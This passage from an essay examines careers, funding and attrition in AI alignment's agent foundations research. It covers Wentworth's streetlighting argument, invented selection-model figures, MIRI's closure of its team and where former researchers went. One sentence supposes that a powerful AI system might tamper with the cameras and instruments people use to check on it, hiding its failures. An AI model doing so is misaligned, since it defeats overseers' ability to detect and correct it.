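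MATS tells its scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without adopting the view on trust. It also tries to house people from different research groups together and invites speakers who disagree with one another. These measures are sensible but depend on having many mentors with different opinions, which agent foundations lacks. Wentworth instead wants the physicists he hopes to recruit to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with its own venues such as the ILIAD conference, so that they don't pick up the field's taste for easier problems. Separation might protect ideas from premature criticism, but it would protect bad ideas as much as good ones.

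Outsiders have also noticed how close-knit the community is. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger said that most academics until recently regarded the community as very fringe. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to "recruit you to their religion", but said that safety had since become an extremely popular topic among students. This will probably help empirical work first, because computer science professors can supervise it without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

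The same few people still fill several roles in agent foundations. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, started LessWrong and is now an evaluator for *Lightcone Commons*. Soares ran MIRI, mentored Larsen at MATS and is also an evaluator. This may be unavoidable in a field of fifteen people, and both probably know more about the subject than any replacement would. But if one of them thinks a newcomer's idea is misguided, the newcomer may hear the same judgment from a mentor, a funder and forum users, and mistake it for three independent opinions.

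## Career prospects when results are slow and hard to judge

Newcomers who find funding for a first year still have to win later grants, and funders usually want to see some results from the last grant before they pay for another. In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argued that this favours people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He calls the pattern streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

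Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment researchers are streetlighting and links to earlier posts that argue the point. He apologizes to the researchers for speculating about what goes on in their heads. He offers two mechanisms to explain how it happened, one about who stays in the field and one about what people choose to think about.

### How hard problems lose people

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have each just finished a computer science degree at a middling university and get a few months to try research through MATS, AI Safety Camp or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could mislead the people checking it. After a few months, she understands much better why the problem is hard and sees that she has no way to make progress on it, so she moves to technical governance,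 the technical side of regulating AI. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges between them. He gets some small results on toy cases and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him.

Wentworth thinks that if Alice had persisted, she would have burned out, or her funders would have noticed, correctly, that she had produced nothing. Nobody in the story behaves foolishly, but it is very hard to measure how much Bob has done for human survival, while anyone can see that he has made progress on something. If the same thing happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on whatever was easy.

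Wentworth is writing about alignment as a whole, so neither problem is specific to agent foundations. His reasoning should apply even more strongly to agent foundations, though, because a good researcher there can go for years without producing anything a funder would recognize.

Wentworth treats the AI companies as a special case. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer, who believes alignment is so difficult that nobody can race safely, and Paul, whose view barely leaves room to argue that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that reaches his staff is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes. The names clearly allude to real people, but Wentworth offers no evidence beyond the story. Still, the incentive to favor views that permit racing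 is plausible, and even a hostile reviewer of the essay accepted that it is real. This incentive affects careers because these companies pay for many of the jobs. A company that expects to align its models by experiment has little use for someone who studies whether an agent could trust its successor.

Wentworth thinks selection cannot be the whole explanation, because he sees newcomers drift towards easier work on their own. His example is Carol, who is interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a powerful AI system might tamper with the cameras and instruments people use to check on it. In extreme cases they would never find out that anything had gone wrong, so they could not improve the system by trial and error or train it on its mistakes. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate instruments. Wentworth counts this as the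 first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and turns back to something easier.

Carol's justification comes afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard version. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about how to justify her work, because the people around her treat it as useful. He believes that arguing her out of one justification only leads her to another.

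Only Alice's story is a selection effect, because Carol stays in the field and just changes which problem she works on. The remedies would differ too. More patient funders might have kept Alice in the field, but Carol could spend all of a ten-year grant on the easier problem.

Alice's story needs little evidence because it follows from how short grants work, but Carol's needs more. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably did what Carol does, adding an assumption and then declaring the level impossible without it. They were wrong, since every level of a puzzle game has a solution. Nobody knows whether Carol's problem can be solved without trustworthy instruments, so she may have flinched from a hard problem or judged correctly.

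One reader asked whether newcomers really flinch like this, since people who point out a new difficulty tend to get credit for it. Another replied that, five years earlier, researchers had said almost openly that they would look for something fundable because the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat and have friends. That reply fits Bob's incentives better than Carol's reflex to flinch. A published review of the essay dismissed the whole approach as "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents fail to agree.

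### What repeated reviews do to a field

Wentworth gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate his selection model. Suppose 100 people begin empirical work and 100 begin theory. Funders review everyone every six months and renew a grant only if the researcher produced a visible result in that time. An empirical researcher produces one with probability 0.8 and a theorist with probability 0.2, independently in each period.

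| Reviews so far | Empirical researchers left | Theorists left | Theorists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 51 | 0.8 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 41 | 0.16 | 0.4% |

After two years, 41% of the empirical researchers remain and 0.16% of the theorists, so a field that began evenly split is 0.4% theorists. Since nobody can employ 0.16 of a person, this means that about six such fields out of seven would have no theorist left from the original hundred. If the chance of a visible result is p for empirical work and q for theory, the theorists' share after n reviews is

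1 / (1 + (p/q)ⁿ).

Here p/q is 4, so each review divides the ratio of theorists to empirical researchers by four. If the two groups start equal in size, theorists make up 20% of the field after one review, and each later review lowers their share further. Recruiting more theorists does little to offset this. If nine theorists started for every empirical researcher, theorists would make up only 3.4% of the field after four reviews.

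The formula has no term for the value of the work, so its result would be the same if one theorem could prevent a catastrophe and every experiment were worthless, or the reverse. Wentworth acknowledges that under his model the easy problems may well be the right ones. A shortage of theorists is therefore poor evidence either that theory has failed or that people are neglecting something important.

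A real field also has newcomers arriving all the time. Theorists in this example stay for seven and a half months on average and empirical researchers for two and a half years, so if equal numbers began each kind of work every six months, theorists would make up 20% of everyone at work. But only about one theorist in 600 would have passed four reviews, compared with 41% of the empirical researchers. Experienced people do most of the mentoring and much of the judging, so newcomers would find almost nobody to teach them theory.

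The example also treats all theorists as equally able, so the reviews only separate the lucky from the unlucky. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 theorists have a promising approach and get a visible result half the time, while the other 80 have a hopeless one and get a result an eighth of the time. The average chance of a result is still 0.2. After one review, ten theorists of each kind remain, so the promising share has risen from a fifth to a half. After four reviews, nearly everyone left has a promising approach, but funders have dropped about 19 of the 20 theorists who had one.

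Longer grants would make a large difference. If funders reviewed people once, after two years, and accepted any result from that time, 59% of the theorists would pass (1 − 0.8⁴), along with almost all the empirical researchers. Theorists would then make up 37% of those remaining. These figures assume that a longer grant doesn't raise anyone's chance of getting a result in a single review period, which stays at 20% for theorists.

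Real funders are also less rigid than those in the example. Altair wrote after three years of research that he had not produced a result. In the example, a theorist has about a one in four chance of going three years without a result, and one who did would have lost the grant after six months. Altair went on to lead a publicly funded group. Funders look at plans and references too, and in 2021 Wentworth thought that most applicants who could clearly explain how they would solve an important problem got funded. His two views are compatible if funders base a first grant on the plan and a renewal on the results, though he doesn't say so.

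People also adapt to what funders want. A theorist who has to show something every six months can write explainers or pick a question with a quick answer. If this raised the chance of a visible result to 0.5, theorists would make up 13% of the field after four reviews. But some of them would have moved to easier problems, so the larger headcount would hide the drift that worries Wentworth in Carol's case.

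The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 is not absurd. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the fellows in its four-month programme have published work from it. Dovetail's first four fellows published no papers. But four people are too few to estimate a rate from, and Anthropic's fellows start on projects that a mentor has already thought through.

### Whether the easy work is the right work

In LessWrong's yearly vote on older posts, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa gave Wentworth's essay −4 points. He also wrote a review, which *The votes are in for the 2024 Review!*, the announcement of the results, singled out as one of the more interesting. Kwa granted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but he thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", meaning that people rightly choose problems they can make progress on. If solving one problem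 would be ten times as valuable as solving another, but a year's work on it is a hundred times less likely to help, then a year spent on the less valuable problem has ten times the expected value.

The invented 0.2 could fit either Kwa's view or Wentworth's. Theorists might make real progress in one period out of five and funders always recognize it, in which case the reviews work as they should. Or theorists might make real progress in half of all periods and funders recognize it only two times in five. The chance of a visible result is still 0.2 and the table stays the same, but funders are now dropping good work. Counting the survivors can't show which is closer to the truth. Someone would have to go back to the abandoned projects years later and compare them with the ones that continued.

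Kwa also thought Wentworth was holding alignment to a very high standard. Following a comment by the researcher Leo Gao, he noted that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth had already accepted this in reply to Gao, but complained that in alignment the poor work also spreads best.

In an earlier comment, Kwa had warned of the opposite danger, that a researcher who never gives up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. He argued that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be mistaken about something. He guessed that this kind of persistence had done about as much harm as streetlighting. The warning is relevant to Alice because Wentworth says she was right to think she had no traction, so a longer grant might only have prolonged her lack of progress.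 This is presumably why he wants different recruits and doesn't propose more patient funders.

Although Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth's essay praised, he only partly agreed with Wentworth. He thought mathematical approaches to alignment were important and neglected, but he found blanket dismissals of everything else silly. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, and he considered research on debate, Bob's topic, vitally important. He wrote that demonstrations of AI systems behaving badly might be less exciting as science but probably influence policy much more than a long conceptual essay. He also conceded that theory may fail or come too late, while ordinary empirical methods succeed.

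Gietelink Oldenziel also worried that antagonizing mainstream researchers would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. Empirical researchers run most of the programmes where newcomers start, so a theorist looking for work may well need their goodwill.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that what matters is where one more researcher would add the most. She agreed that mainstream work is valuable, but expected an additional theorist to add more because so many people already do mainstream work. She also thought Wentworth was right to worry that attracting talent and money to theory would get harder as the mainstream grew. Her argument can hold even if Kwa is right about tractability, because a harder subject may still be the better choice for the next person when almost everyone else is working on the easier one. Kosoy leads a theoretical research programme, so she has an interest in this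 conclusion, but she probably wouldn't lead one if she didn't believe it.

The reviewer who gave the essay +4 points would rather see a field that develops deep scientific understanding than one that aims to solve a single problem. On that view, Alice may have quit too soon. She could not solve her problem, but after a few months she understood much better why it was hard, and that would count as a result. She would still have had to write it up so that a funder could judge it.

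### Problems that outsiders can't see

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had tried to solve the hard part of alignment for about a decade, argued in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them are less likely to get funding, research posts, mentorship and collaborators. Alice lost out because she had no results, but on Benson-Tilsen's account researchers can be at a disadvantage even before results are expected, because an outsider may not understand what the question is.

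The kind of work he recommends makes this worse. He advises beginners to invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AI system and then find the fundamental reason each one can't work, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. After a year of this, a person may understand the problem far better but have only refuted ideas to show for it. He also tells researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding, and to attack that idea quickly. A funder who asks for results every six months discourages them from doing so.

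Benson-Tilsen does not equate the important problems with agent foundations. He thinks that people who talk only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are still choosing problems that are easier to work on. In the comments, he compared alignment to reaching the moon from the technology of ancient Greece. He likened current empirical research mostly to drawing nicer sketches of the moon by eye, and some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to telescopes. He compared most agent foundations to mathematicians playing around, which is healthy and builds towards the calculus a moon rocket needs, but takes a very long time. If he is right, Wentworth's selection effect also operates within agent foundations, because a researcher can show a funder a theorem more easily than a half-formed account of what a value is.

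People are probably already working on the problems that are both important and easy to explain, so the important problems that remain neglected will mostly be illegible, or hard to explain. But many ideas are illegible because they are confused, so a funder learns very little about a proposal from its illegibility alone. Researchers can also use the argument to excuse any failure to convince others. Adam Shai, whom Gietelink Oldenziel quoted with approval, thought that persuading other people, often through a concrete experiment or model, is one of the main ways to find out whether an idea is any good. Benson-Tilsen presents his advice as one person's opinion, without evidence or justification.

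He doesn't urge everyone to take the risk either. He thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more powerful, and he says the guide is not for people who mainly want a job. He advises those who go ahead to avoid committing themselves to sacrifices and to "always leave lines of retreat as much as feasible". They can balance the hard problem with some more legible work. If the work demands too much of them, he would like them to say so and stop, rather than take a related job and persuade themselves that they are still working on the hard part.

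This is sensible advice, but keeping a fallback takes time. Byrnes had one while he kept his job, and he found doing alignment as a hobby exhausting. If someone spends half of each week on work that others can easily judge, preparation that would take two years full-time takes four.

### What each path leads to

Anthropic provides the clearest figures for the empirical path. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. If that rate holds for 200 people, at least 70 got jobs at one company in less than two years, more than four times the narrow count of fifteen people in agent foundations. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows get safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

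These figures come from an advertisement for the fellowship and describe people Anthropic had already selected, probably with hiring in mind, so some would have found such a job without it. The advertisement doesn't include how long those hired stayed. Even so, the company can easily check who joined its staff, and a firm recruiting this many people has little need to exaggerate.

The programme also gives its fellows much of what a theorist has to find alone. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, which is as much as the grant that paid for Dovetail's entire first fellowship.

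Nobody seems to have counted the lasting posts in agent foundations. McAleese's figure of 8 full-time equivalents is a rough ceiling for posts at dedicated organizations in 2025, and even those may not all be lasting, since Dovetail works on a grant. Universities employ some people in the broad count, perhaps mostly for other work. MIRI, once the obvious place to apply, closed its agent foundations team in 2024. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, 80,000 Hours had by then made governance research its top recommended career, after four years of recommending technical safety, so Alice was following the standard advice.

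If Dovetail kept the same share of its fellows as Anthropic does, a round like the later one, in which six people introduced themselves on LessWrong, would add about two permanent members to a group of five. At the 2026 rate of pay, those two would cost about £125,000 a year, and each further round would add about the same amount to the group's yearly costs.

The empirical path also has a harsh filter, but it comes earlier. MATS now rejects about 95% of applicants. Those it rejects have lost the effort of applying and can try something else. A theorist who enters the field but can't stay may find out only after a year or two of preparation, and one without savings will have gone without other income for much of that time.

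Such a person could fall back on Anthropic's programme. Applicants do not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and the company mentions successful fellows from physics and mathematics. However, it says it cares most about the ability to carry out research. A theorist with two years of unfinished definitions may have that ability but would struggle to demonstrate it.

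## Where people go when they leave agent foundations

The best-documented departures from agent foundations were at MIRI, which closed its team for this research in 2024. The researchers lost their jobs, but several continued the same work. Other former MIRI theorists moved to experiments, policy or a different subject, and some have explained why.

### How MIRI came to close the team

MIRI gave up on a research programme in December 2020 and closed its agent foundations team in 2024, two separate decisions that are easy to confuse. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares dated the agent foundations agenda to 2014. The programme that MIRI later gave up on started in 2017, and the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) said that work on agent foundations would continue alongside it. In the new programme, MIRI was looking for a way to build powerful AI that people could align and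 that didn't rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that produces nearly all modern AI models. This involved much more engineering than agent foundations.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Both men also thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon they expected human-level general AI. Some of the project's staff left MIRI because the work that suited them had ended, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to new experiments.

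MIRI continued its agent foundations research after this decision. Soares's colleagues listed Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as their most interesting public work of 2020. When a LessWrong reader took the statement to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the 2017 directions. But agent foundations was in a weaker position than this reply suggests. It had not been MIRI's main focus since 2017, and a colleague later said that the team's research had continued throughout but had "stuttered a bit" as the team went remote and its membership changed.

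For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan. One employee explained that MIRI made sure someone funded any idea with even a tiny scrap of hope, and would put everything into an idea with a significant amount of hope. At that point several ideas met the lower standard and none met the higher one. Agent foundations presumably met the lower one, since MIRI was still paying for it.

MIRI changed its priorities during 2023 and explained the change early in 2024. Its leaders already doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI decided to focus on persuading governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and made research a lower priority. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research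 was MIRI's real strength beyond the short term and that its experience in agent foundations could produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

A few months later MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status and raise its own restricted funds. They decided against both, while praising the team's "stellar work".

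Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and, thanks to large donations in 2020 and 2021, ran no fundraiser until late 2025. If the team had ten people, as McAleese estimated, and each cost the $144,000 a year that Demski later asked for, the team would have cost $1.44 million a year, about a fifth of what MIRI spent in 2025.

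Several readers objected to the closure. One argued that halting AI is useful because it gives people more time, so an organization campaigning for a halt should want to support research on the unsolved problems. The same reader asked how Garrabrant and Demski would earn a living. Someone at MIRI answered that it still sponsored some alignment research and that agent foundations was good on balance, but that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in it to keep funding it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems become able to speed up research. After talking to the team, this reader decided that the researchers would be better off with their own institution than inside one that did not believe in their work.

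During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which of its past projects had succeeded. An employee, speaking personally, named the agent foundations team as "a slam dunk at the time", saying it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Someone helping to raise money has a reason to praise past projects, but the same employee said that MIRI's ambitious later research push had produced essentially nothing. The qualification "at the time" is also important, because someone can think the team was an excellent investment in 2015 but a poor one by 2024.

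### Demski and Garrabrant after MIRI

Demski first attended a MIRI workshop in 2012 and had worked at MIRI full time since 2017. The decision about the team took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and then he had to look for jobs and grants. By the time he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August, a little over a month after losing his job, several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before rather than change direction, and he took their advice.

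Demski's finances show how close even a well-known researcher can come to having to stop. In a funding request he wrote for the end of 2024, he budgeted $144,000 for a year. This covered health insurance for himself and one dependant, and pay of $60 an hour, which was 60% of what he thought he could earn elsewhere. He had applied that summer to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $10,000 while it considered his application, then turned it down. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer. His donation page brought in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he was asking for.

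A private donor solved the problem before Demski posted the request. The two then spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer the funds. They settled on Manifund, a site for funding individual projects, through which the donor was due to send $100,000. By January 2026 Demski was raising money for 2027. He had a doctorate in computer science, 19 academic-style papers and one of the highest scores on LessWrong. A newcomer with the same idea and the same refusals would probably have had to take another job.

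Since leaving, Demski has continued to work on agent foundations, though not exclusively. He ran an AI Safety Camp project with four students, two of whom became co-authors of the paper on trust, and the project's weekly meetings have continued. He published a second paper, wrote a post every day for a month, and agreed to mentor at MATS in summer 2026, after failing to get a place as a mentor the year before. In the *Understanding Trust Project Update* he said that most of his hope for a better account of agency came from a theory of concepts by his former colleague Sam Eisenstat. He had also written up some ideas for research on language models and found someone interested in trying experiments.

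Garrabrant doesn't seem to have published an account of his plans or income like Demski's. MIRI said that he would continue as an independent researcher, and Arb Research's 2025 survey credits him with one or two theory outputs. The team did not move to a new organization together. A supporter set up the Agent Foundations Field Network and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members, but the network received only relatively small amounts, and the members mostly went back to applying for funding individually.

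### Other people who did theory at MIRI

A separate group at MIRI worked on theory with Soares in 2022 and 2023. Thomas Kwa, who later criticized Wentworth's essay, described it in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written conversation on LessWrong. The group began by trying to characterize the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities spread to new situations but its good behaviour does not. It ended up studying idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares met the group for about four hours a day, one week in six. The members usually examined a problem, decided it was intractable or beside the point, and dropped it after a few days or months. Kwa thought they learned very little from most of these failures.

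Kwa went part-time after about six months and left after a year for work with better feedback, in interpretability and in AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He blamed the group's inexperience (apart from one member with a master's degree in physics, nobody had more than a year and a half of research experience), Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Secrecy made things worse, because Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the group, for the same reason that MIRI kept its research private. When the group finally discussed its work with an outside researcher, the researcher found enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier.

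James Lucassen, another member, had no such clear destination. In *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI* he wrote that a year at MIRI had convinced him that its research was hard and terrible, but not that everyone else's was worse. He gave himself until the end of September 2023 to work out which research would help, but spent two more months on the question after that deadline while his work slowly came to a halt. Eventually he applied for whatever training was available, which was mostly empirical. A month-long course in London revived him. He then led two small student projects and took a job in AI security at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded mainly by the US Department of Defense.

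Tsvi Benson-Tilsen moved furthest from the subject. He had worked at MIRI on the foundations of rational agency. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead*, he concluded after seven years that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to work out how to make AI safe. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes changing the genes that children inherit, partly so that more of them will be very intelligent. In a 2025 interview, Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, he also argued for stopping the development of human-level AI. He has suggested that much smarter people might be able to solve alignment very quickly, and that it may be harder to quickly persuade the world to stop.

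The table adds a few others who worked on theory at MIRI or were fellows there, and whose later work is easy to trace.

| Person | At MIRI | What they did next | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | agent foundations team | agent foundations, independently | thinks the work is neglected; others advised him to continue |
| Scott Garrabrant | agent foundations team | independent research | MIRI closed the team |
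| Sam Eisenstat | foundations of reasoning and agency | theory of concepts | none found |
| Alex Altair | fellow | agent foundations, at Dovetail | wants a mathematical account of agents |
| Jeremy Gillen | Kwa's group | theory of corrigibility | none found |
| Thomas Kwa | Kwa's group | interpretability and control | better feedback |
| James Lucassen | Kwa's group | empirical training, then AI security | unsure what would help; took the training available |
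| Peter Barnett | Kwa's group | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | none found |
| Nate Soares | early work on tiling, later ran MIRI | policy and communications | theory too slow |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | first stated the tiling problem | policy and communications | theory too slow |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | foundations of rational agency | human genetics | thinks nobody is smart enough yet |

Five of the eleven still work on theory. Three moved to policy or communications, two to empirical or security work, and one to another field. These are individual cases, not a cohort study, so the proportions don't show how often people leave. The table overrepresents people who write about themselves or whose employers describe them. It omits two members of Kwa's group, Vivek Hebbar and Thomas Larsen, and probably many former interns and workshop participants who tried theory briefly. It also covers only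 one organization, so it can't show why people leave Dovetail or give up independent research.

### Reasons for leaving

MIRI's leaders thought powerful AI would arrive before the theory was ready. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate put human-level general AI nine years away. Demski accepts much of this argument. In his funding request, he named slow progress as the biggest problem with his research and noted that work this abstract often takes decades to reach an application. He thought that more talented people, or help from AI itself, might speed it up, though perhaps not in time.

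Benson-Tilsen's reason sounds similar but has different consequences. Someone who thinks the field needs 30 years and has ten could still hope for a long international halt, but someone who thinks present-day people can't solve the problem would not expect 30 more years of the same effort to help much. Soares and Yudkowsky held both views by early 2024, when they argued that people should become more intelligent before attempting alignment.

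Outsiders often doubt that theory bears on deep learning, but nobody in the table gives this as the main reason for leaving. Kwa came closest, since some of his group's work concerned symbolic reasoning systems, which follow explicit rules and are quite unlike neural networks. But he complained mainly that the group couldn't find problems that were both relevant and tractable. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* takes the opposite view from these outsiders. It argues that a mind able to reflect on itself will keep only the goals that somehow survive reflection, so the basic problem remains even if the old work on tiling and decision theory failed. On this view, most people working on current models aren't thinking about that problem at all.

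No one in the table cites running out of money as their reason for leaving, though it nearly decided Demski's case. People who left for that reason may not have written about it. Money may also have influenced Lucassen, who turned to empirical work partly because "most of the mentorship and opportunities" were there. Funding creates those opportunities.

Higher pay doesn't appear among the stated reasons either, and Benson-Tilsen's case counts against it. He reported on the project page *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* that he had raised nothing and was "burning through my meager personal savings". Good company seems to matter more, at least in the accounts people give. Lucassen had avoided everyone for months because he was embarrassed by his lack of progress, but on his London course he easily worked ten-hour days, surrounded by people to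 whom he could explain his half-formed ideas. At MIRI he had worked under rules that made such conversations difficult. MIRI chose those rules, so they are weak evidence about whether theory itself is lonely.

### Whether the departures were a loss

The case that people were right to leave begins with MIRI's decision to stop the research. Its leaders had supported the work for about a decade, had seen the unpublished results and had money to continue. They also had strong reasons to want it to succeed, since Yudkowsky and Soares had built their reputations partly on it. Kwa and Lucassen each spent a year on theory and then moved to fields where they could learn from their mistakes. If powerful AI is less than ten years away, a research programme that needs several decades is a poor use of a talented person's time unless something changes.

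The halt that MIRI is campaigning for would be such a change, and this weakens its case for dropping the research. Suppose the theory needs 20 years, and the chance that it gets them is 5% without a halt and 90% with one. These figures are invented. If the chance of a halt is 10%, the theory gets its 20 years with probability

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135,

and two-thirds of that comes from the worlds with a halt. If campaigning doubled the chance of a halt to 20%, the probability would rise to 0.22. The better MIRI's campaign does, the more the theory is worth. MIRI could reply that its own attention is limited and that others can fund the theory, and by its account it still thinks the work should exist. But Demski's search for money and the small sums raised for his former colleagues suggest that others were not ready to take over in 2024.

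MIRI's pessimism is also weaker evidence against agent foundations than it first appears. The failure MIRI announced in 2020 was in a different programme, and the group that Kwa joined had little experience and saw its mentor for one week in six. Soares couldn't say whether the 2017 work failed because of poor execution or bad theory. One commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the particular work MIRI had funded was unlikely to yield much, but remained optimistic about other theoretical work, such as natural abstractions. This seems reasonable, because MIRI's leaders know their own projects far better than other people's.

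The loss is clearest for tiling. Demski said in late 2024 that the others who had worked on it had moved on, and that he knew of nobody else continuing apart from the students he was about to teach. Many results were unpublished, so if he had left too, a newcomer would have had to rediscover them. In a field this small, one departure can end a line of research for years because few other people know the same things. MIRI's decision to close the team was defensible given what its leaders believed, but closing it before the team had written up what it knew made the loss greater than necessary.

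The decision probably also discouraged people who never worked at MIRI. When MIRI explained its new strategy, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. A researcher whom MIRI had supported later wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. Some of them may be right, but they reached that conclusion without examining the theory themselves.

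### What polls of the field can show

Surveys of current agent foundations researchers leave out people who have left the field. Suppose 20 people enter, 15 lose faith in it and leave, and the other five stay and remain confident. A poll of current researchers would show 100% confidence and a poll of those who left would show none, while a poll of all 20 would show the true figure of 25%.

If seven of the 15 instead left because their grants ended and still believed in the work, 12 of the 20 would be confident, or 60%, including all the current researchers and 47% of the leavers. The two groups would differ for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research, so anyone comparing them needs to know why people left. The repeated reviews in Wentworth's model would affect a poll in the same way, because funders remove confident theorists along with doubtful ones.

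The unanimity of the five is also no evidence for or against the theory. Suppose a newcomer would keep believing in the theory with probability one-half if it were sound and one-quarter if it were not, and that everyone who stops believing leaves. Those who remain would be unanimous in either case. But the number who remain is evidence. If the 20 decide independently, the probability that a particular five stay and the other 15 leave is 0.5²⁰ if the theory is sound and 0.25⁵ × 0.75¹⁵ if it is not. The second probability is about 14 times the first, so this result would be fairly strong evidence against the theory.

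That conclusion depends heavily on the 20 people having judged independently. If all 15 who left did so because they trusted one leader who had lost faith, while the five who stayed made up their own minds, there would be only six separate judgements, five for the theory and one against. The same headcount would then favour the theory by about 21 to one. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and those who stay also influence one another. When many people leave soon after a respected organization gives up, an outsider shouldn't count each departure as an independent judgement.

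The people in the table don't divide as neatly as those in the example. Demski stayed but concedes that his work may come too late, and Benson-Tilsen left but still thinks the hard problem is real. MIRI's poll on when human-level AI will arrive also has a selection effect, because someone who expected it in 2080 would have had less reason to work there. Even a poll that reaches the right people can mislead if they don't feel comfortable answering candidly. The researcher who wrote that MIRI had declared defeat also criticized it for having an echo chamber and poor organization, but had mostly not felt comfortable saying such things while on its payroll, though MIRI had never asked for silence.

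## Proposals to let more people in

When a researcher leaves a field this small, a line of work may stop unless someone replaces them. People have proposed recruiting trained physicists, teaching newcomers in month-long courses, paying researchers for longer, and publishing the work in forms outsiders can judge.

### Recruiting people who already have the skills

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes avoiding the long preparation by recruiting people who already have roughly a physics postdoc's skills, mainly physicists, into a mostly separate community. The essay gives no budget and doesn't say who would approach them. He thinks the separation might happen without planning if enough physicists arrive, and cites the ILIAD conference as an early sign.

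The proposal would help a trained physicist who has never come across the field, but not someone who lacks the preparation. It would be cheap because universities have already paid for the training. However, the field would also inherit the universities' selection effects, including the strong link with parents' education that Morgan's survey found among American academics.

Thomas Kwa, who voted against the essay, summed up its solution as "recruit smarter people to the field" and found it neither interesting nor insightful. The objection is fair to the proposal as Wentworth states it. People in every field want smarter recruits, and a plan has to explain how to reach them, how they will support themselves and why they would leave physics.

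Iliad, which runs the conference, has since supplied part of a plan. About 120 people attended the first conference in Berkeley in 2024, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), and Iliad has held one each year since. In August 2026, it followed the conference with a three-week course at the same venue, chose students by their estimated mathematical strength, and offered each $5,000 for travel and housing. A physicist who came to the conference out of curiosity could therefore stay and learn the subject. Iliad doesn't seem to have published how many attendees were new to alignment or how many went on to work in it, so the conference may mostly gather people who were already interested.

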